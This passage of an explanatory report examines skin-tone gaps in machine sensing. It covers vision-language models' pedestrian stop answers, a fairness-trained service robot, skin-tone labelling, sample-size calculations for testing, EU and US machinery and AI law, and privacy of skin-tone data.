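| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | "Indian" 50%, most other groups below 4% |

The low stop rates are a bigger problem than the gaps. Each model had just answered that the car needed to stop, yet Qwen-2.5-VL then answered that it should not stop for 93% of the people it classified as "fair white". A car that followed these answers would be dangerous to everyone, so no carmaker could sensibly use the models this way.

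Qwen-2.5-VL did not consistently stop more often as skin became whiter, although Yoldas and colleagues write that it did. It stopped for 6% of people with "brown" skin and for fewer with "medium" skin. SPHINX showed the opposite tendency to the one they describe, stopping twice as often for people it labelled Black as for those it labelled White, so the models do not share a single bias against dark skin.

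Poor street lighting or the pedestrian's distance could also be a simpler explanation for the zero for dark skin. The model guessed skin tone from the picture, so either may have led it to label people as dark-skinned, and either could also make it less likely to stop. Asking first whether the pedestrian meant to cross removes some of these differences between scenes, but not all. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings may influence the image test and call it less robust than the text test.

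Editing the pictures would separate the effect of skin tone from that of the surroundings. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) does this for models that name what people are doing in videos. It changes a person's skin colour, runs the video through the model again and counts how often the named action changes or becomes wrong. A similar test of stopping decisions could show the same pedestrian on the same road with light and dark skin. The edits would have to look realistic, because a model might react to an odd-looking picture instead of the skin tone.

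GPT-4o refused to guess the traits of people in the images, which protects privacy but meant that Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of the image test. Edited pictures would avoid this problem too, because the researchers would already know which skin tone each one showed.

These results, like the tests of pedestrian detectors, can't be applied directly to cars on the road. Apart from GPT-4o, the models were small, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they answered questions about single images or descriptions. Separate automatic braking might keep a car that is slow to give way from hitting anyone, but people who wait longer may lose patience and step into traffic.

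### Learning to treat people alike

Newer robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a model by skin tone, although the field moves quickly and one may already exist. A gap would be harder to find than in the studies above, because there might be no written label such as "Black" to remove and no yes or no answer to count. The gap might show up only in the robot's movements, such as an arm that moves a little later or stops a little further away.

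Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) explain how a robot could learn to treat groups of people differently even if nobody tells it about race or gender. A robot that learns to move by copying people also copies how they behave around others. If the people in its training data kept further away from some groups, the robot could learn to do the same from its camera images. Leaving out skin tone as a separate input would not prevent this, because the images still show it. Their paper, *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, which they call the first survey of the subject, found that fairness had received little attention in robot learning compared with other uses of machine learning.

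In *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to correct unequal treatment during training. Their simulated robot served customers in a restaurant and received each customer's race, gender, age, disability status and Fitzpatrick skin type as labels. The researchers recorded whether it ignored a customer, responded late, served them from the wrong distance or came within half a metre, which they counted as risky.

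For each problem, they calculated the difference between how often it happened to a group and how often it happened to everyone else. A score of 0.10 means a gap of 10 percentage points. They then penalised the robot during training when a detector classed its behaviour as biased. The detector was based partly on the judgements of 24 volunteers. The table shows the results for one of the two training methods, averaged over groups.

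| Problem | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a customer | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| Wrong distance | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Late response | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| Risky closeness | 0.079 | 0.147 |
| Average | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The average gap fell, but the gap in risky closeness almost doubled. Zhu and colleagues had proposed penalizing physical risk most heavily, yet in the experiment they weighted all four problems equally. The robot could therefore improve its overall score by ignoring fewer people, even as the gap widened in the problem most likely to cause an injury.

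The average also combines different kinds of people, so a gap by skin type could be larger or smaller than these figures. Because the robot received each customer's skin type as a label, the experiment doesn't show whether a camera would detect everyone equally well. Liu and colleagues recommend that deployers of humanoid robots report fairness measures. Zhu and colleagues' results are a good reason to report physical risk separately, since the gap in physical risk grew while their average improved.

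## Designing a skin tone test before release

None of the machines described so far appears to have gone on sale with published miss rates for each skin tone. A manufacturer could measure these rates by following much the same steps for a tap, a saw or a car. The manufacturer would define the machine's action and the error that does harm, choose a measure of skin tone, and recruit people and set conditions that match the machine's real use. It would set the largest acceptable gap between skin tones before collecting data, test the complete machine, and keep checking after release. The main obstacle is the number of people needed, because showing that a rare error is no more common on dark skin can take more than a thousand trials per group.

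### From the action to the harm

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imaginary forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The harmful error here is failing to detect a person, because the forklift then doesn't brake. For a pulse oximeter, the harmful error is a reassuring reading when the patient's oxygen is low, so a test should count those readings as well as averaging the errors.

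A simple estimate shows how much a gap in miss rates matters:

expected harm = exposures × miss rate × chance that no backup works × severity

Exposures are the times when the machine has to sense the person. The table uses invented numbers for a tap and the forklift brake. Severity is measured in days of health lost each time everything fails. In this example, both machines miss 2% of light-skinned people and 4% of dark-skinned people.

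| | Tap | Forklift brake |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per person per year | 2,000 | 1 |
| Chance that no backup works | 5% | 10% |
| Severity | 0.001 days | 500 days |
| Expected harm, light skin | 0.002 days a year | 1 day a year |
| Expected harm, dark skin | 0.004 days a year | 2 days a year |

Someone the tap's sensor misses can use another basin, while someone the forklift's sensor misses depends on the driver to brake. A dark-skinned person loses about three minutes of health a year from a 2-point gap at the tap, and a day a year from the same gap near the forklift.

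Equal miss rates can also lead to unequal harm. If dark-skinned staff spend twice as many hours on the warehouse floor as light-skinned staff, they face twice the expected harm from a brake that misses both groups equally often.

### Measuring skin directly

When volunteers attend a test in person, testers can measure their skin with an instrument, ideally on the part of the body that the machine senses. For a near-infrared sensor, the most useful measurement is the skin's reflectance at the sensor's wavelength. The individual typology angle (ITA) and the Monk scale describe visible colour, but recording them as well lets testers compare the results with other tests.

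A single number from light to dark leaves out hue. ITA uses lightness (L*) and the blue-to-yellow value (b*) but ignores a*, which runs from green to red. In 2023, researchers at Sony AI proposed adding the hue angle as a second dimension:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*) × 180 / π

Two people with L* = 60 and b* = 15 both have an ITA of about 34°. If one has a* = 15 and the other has a* = 8, their hue angles are 45° and about 62°, so the second person's skin is yellower. A camera that finds hands partly by colour might detect one person's hands better than the other's, and testers who recorded only ITA could not tell why. Hue should matter much less for a sensor that uses one infrared wavelength.

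### Labelling skin tone from photographs

Many developers test on existing photographs, where people have to judge skin tone by eye. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) studied how well people do this in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. The team, which included Ellis Monk, photographed 19 people in good and bad light and assigned each person a shade from the skin tone scale Monk created. Trained workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled the pictures, with 25 labels per image.

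Workers in the same region agreed closely, scoring 0.90 to 0.96 on the well-lit pictures and 0.82 to 0.95 on the difficult ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median label from all the regions was within one shade of Monk's choice for 18 of the 19 people, and its average distance from his choice was the same in good and bad light.

These results are encouraging, but Monk's labels were also judgements made from photographs, so the study measured agreement with him rather than with an instrument. An error of one shade can also put someone in the wrong group. For example, the US oximeter proposal starts its darkest group at shade 8, so a person whose shade is 7 would be placed in that group if labelled 8.

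Labels also differed between regions. In a smaller study by the same team, professional photographers in India tended to place the same person at shades 3 to 5, while those in the US chose 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten labels for each difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. They advise against calculating ITA from ordinary photographs, because lighting changes the result.

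How researchers set up the task can also affect how much labellers agree. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people label skin tone. Agreement changed significantly with the order of shades on the scale and the type of image, such as whether it showed a face. The choice of scale and the labellers' own skin tone had no significant effect. Barrett and colleagues also reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used skin tone labels. Only nine described their labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone.

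Errors in labelling skin tone usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 2% of light-skinned people and 6% of dark-skinned people, the two groups are the same size, and labellers put 15% of each in the wrong group. The measured miss rates become 2.6% and 5.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.8, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many people. Poor lighting can make a gap look larger, because people in dim pictures may both look darker and be harder to detect.

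### Sony's image collection

Developers who want to test on photographs also need permission from the people in them. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people who agreed to take part. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) say that participants received at least their country's minimum wage and reported their own skin tone and ancestry. Participants can withdraw their images at any time.

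Collecting the images for FHIBE cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $74 per image, excluding the work of 25 Sony staff. That price is high for a small company but modest for a carmaker. Anyone who accepts the terms can use FHIBE for free.

Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) lists problems that researchers used the collection to find, including models that misjudged gender from hairstyles, associated African ancestry with rural settings or produced toxic text. These findings do not include a miss rate by skin tone. Developers could use the collection to measure one, because it includes outlines of people and supports tests of person detection.

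FHIBE is a useful check on a model but cannot replace a test of the machine. Its participants are all adults, although pedestrian detectors miss children most often. The photographs come from cameras with at least 8 megapixels, and the rules excluded fisheye lenses and most motion blur, so they look very different from an image of a hand slipping towards a saw. The collection also has fewer people with lighter skin than intended, whereas the usual shortage is of people with darker skin. Sony's terms forbid using it to evaluate some high-risk workplace applications, so the maker of an industrial machine would need to check whether the terms allow its use for that product.

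### How many trials a test needs

A machine that makes no errors in a test can still make them in use. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

After 100 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A manufacturer that tests only dark-skinned volunteers can use this calculation to judge whether the machine is safe enough for them, but not whether it works better for other people.

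Comparing two groups takes more trials. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The table shows the sample sizes needed to detect a doubling of the miss rate.

| Miss rates | Independent trials per group |
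|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Gaps are harder to detect in machines that make fewer errors. The groups should also be about the same size. If only 10% of 2,280 volunteers had dark skin, as might happen with ordinary recruitment, the chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4% would fall from 80% with equal groups to about a third.

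Filming each volunteer for longer does little to solve this, because successive frames usually show the same person in the same light, pose and clothes. Statisticians allow for this with

effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between results from the same person. Suppose 20 people appear in 100 frames each and r is 0.5. The 2,000 frames are worth only about 40 independent trials. Without a single miss, the true rate could still be 7.5%, not the 0.15% that 2,000 independent trials would imply.

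Repeated trials are more useful if the conditions change between them. If each volunteer does ten trials in different light, positions and clothing, r might fall to 0.1. About 217 people per group could then provide the equivalent of 1,140 independent trials.

A test that measures detection distance or delay needs fewer people than one that counts misses. Suppose the distances at which the forklift detects people have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The test would need only about 63 people per group to find a 1-metre difference in average distance between two skin tones. Measuring distance would reveal this gap before it caused any misses in the test. It could still overlook a rare complete failure, so the manufacturer should count misses too.

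### Fixing the largest acceptable gap

The manufacturer should choose the limit before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could pick the detection threshold, lighting or skin tone groups that make the gap look smallest. The harm estimate offers one way to choose. If the extra harm to any group should be no more than 0.1 days of health per person per year, the largest acceptable gap for the forklift brake is

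0.1 / (1 × 0.10 × 500) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

The same calculation for the tap gives a limit of 100 points, so a tap that never worked for dark-skinned people would only just reach it. That is plainly unacceptable. The calculation leaves out dignity, so manufacturers need a stricter limit for low-risk machines than physical harm alone would justify.

A test that finds no statistically significant gap does not show that the machine works equally well, because a small test would probably find none even if one existed. As in the US oximeter proposal, the upper end of the gap's confidence interval should be below the largest acceptable gap. If the true miss rate is 2% in both groups, showing that the gap is below 2 points takes about 770 independent trials per group. Showing that it is below 0.2 points takes about 77,000, far more than a manufacturer could run with volunteers. If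 the true miss rate is 0.1% in both groups, about 3,900 per group are enough to show that the gap is below 0.2 points, so reducing misses for everyone also makes it easier to show that a machine is fair.

### Testing the whole machine and monitoring it in use

The test should cover the complete machine, from the light reaching the sensor to the brake or blade, and use the threshold and software that customers will get. Testing the sensor alone can't show whether a late detection matters. If the machine is dangerous, volunteers can trigger the sensor while the blade or wheels are locked, and testers can measure the stopping time separately with a dummy.

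The test should include the worst conditions the manufacturer expects in normal use, such as dim light, a dirty lens, work gloves and a background close to the person's skin colour. Every skin tone group should go through all of these conditions in random order. If the dark-skinned volunteers all came on a cloudy afternoon, the test could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of the weather. Staff who judge the results should not know which group a trial belongs to.

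Software updates that affect detection can change the miss rates, so the manufacturer should repeat at least part of the test after each one.

Accident reports alone would rarely reveal a gap after release. Suppose 1,000 forklifts each face one emergency a year, and a tenth of those emergencies involve a dark-skinned person. At a miss rate of 4%, the brakes would miss four such people a year on average. But four misses in one year would not be surprising even at a rate of 2%, where the average would be two.

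Machines can collect more informative data. A forklift with lidar could save the camera image whenever the lidar detects an obstacle that the camera software misses, and staff could check those images for people. A saw that checks the operator's hands at start-up could record failed checks. These records would identify operators it often fails to recognise, and the saw would not need to store anyone's skin tone.

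### What European and US law requires

The main law for machinery sold in the EU will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by the testing company TÜV NORD, states that it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two. The regulation does not cover cars or most household appliances.

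The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and degree of injury, much like the harm estimate above. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then remove or reduce them. They must also allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and enable users to test safety functions. These provisions do not mention skin tone or set a maximum performance gap between skin tones. But a manufacturer that knows its sensor may work worse on dark skin would struggle to justify omitting this from the risk assessment.

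A European Parliament summary lists six categories of products that must also have an outside examination, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this category covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory, like the one in the Hand Guard saw.

The EU's AI Act has more specific duties for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training and test data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used, and a check for biases that could affect health and safety. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Neither article mentions skin tone or sets a maximum gap. The high-risk duties apply to an AI safety component only if the product also requires an outside conformity assessment, which the manufacturer can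 sometimes replace by following official standards.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties and removed machinery from their direct scope.

| Product | How the AI Act's high-risk duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
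| AI safety components in cars | Through future vehicle rules | No single date |

A medical device model on sale before the 2028 date has to meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly. The European Commission still has to write the new requirements for machinery. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on data, accuracy, monitoring products in use, and reporting serious incidents.

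Trade union officials Ståhl and Romani say the change leaves workers' protection uncertain. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as automatic braking. The Omnibus definition covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure endangers people. That should include the forklift brake and the Hand Guard, even though German examiners called the Hand Guard an assistance system.

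"Limbo" also overstates the gap in protection, because the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, makes this point and notes that no official standards for AI exist yet under that law. Manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but the standards bodies have published only one so far, on quality management. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A manufacturer that wants to test for a skin tone gap today has to choose its own method and limit.

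The US has no general law that requires a skin tone test before release. Its rules differ by product, and neither the FDA's draft on oximeters nor the automatic braking standard appears to require manufacturers to compare results across skin tones. Workplace rules require employers to guard dangerous machine parts but don't address whether a sensor detects every worker's hands. Companies must report serious product defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but only once they have information that points to a defect.

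### Equal errors or fewer errors

People can agree that a gap is unfair but disagree about how to close it. The table compares four hypothetical designs for a machine that senses 80 light-skinned people for every 20 dark-skinned ones.

| Design | Misses, light skin | Misses, dark skin | Misses per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 24 |
| B | 3% | 3% | 30 |
| C | 4% | 4% | 40 |
| D | 1% | 2.5% | 13 |

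If D is available, it is the best choice, because it misses fewer people than C in both groups, even though C is more equal. Making a machine worse for light-skinned people without improving it for anyone else protects nobody. D's remaining gap is a reason to keep improving it.

Choosing between A and B is harder. A causes fewer misses in total, which matters if someone could lose a hand with each miss. But under A, dark-skinned people face twice the risk that light-skinned people do, often from a machine they did not choose and cannot avoid. B lowers dark-skinned people's risk by a quarter but raises light-skinned people's by half. No calculation can settle how much extra risk to one group is worth accepting to reduce another's.

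A manufacturer can often avoid the choice by lowering the detection threshold for everyone, if more false alarms are acceptable. They usually are for a tap or a saw but may not be for a car or a ventilator, so the dispute matters more for machines like those. For most machines, it would be reasonable to limit both the miss rate for every group and the gap between groups. The limit on the miss rate rules out a machine that is equally dangerous for everyone, and the limit on the gap stops a manufacturer from ignoring a large difference because even the higher miss rate is tolerable.

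### Skin tone records and privacy

Measuring a skin tone gap requires recording people's skin tone, but the record can reveal their racial or ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Someone could also use names, faces and skin tone labels together to identify or discriminate against the people in a test.

FHIBE shows that consent reduces this problem but does not remove it. Sony keeps names separate from the images, removes bystanders and forbids users to identify participants, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that Sony cannot guarantee anonymity. If someone withdraws, Sony issues a new version and tells users to delete the old one, but it cannot undo research or products that already used the person's image. Withdrawals also change the collection, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

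Avoiding the data can also harm the people whose privacy developers meant to protect, because it leaves any gap in place. Alice Xiang, who led the project, told Sony AI that even a basic check for bias is difficult without ethically collected images. Sony AI says this has led some developers not to check at all.

The Omnibus allows AI developers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need it. On a literal reading, the permission does not cover high-risk AI in machinery, because most of the AI Act no longer applies to such AI. A saw or forklift maker can instead ask volunteers for explicit consent.

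A laboratory test needs very little personal data. For each trial, the manufacturer can keep a random code for the volunteer, an ITA value, the conditions and the result. It can delete the names and pictures after checking them. The machine does not need to classify anyone's skin tone once it is on sale.
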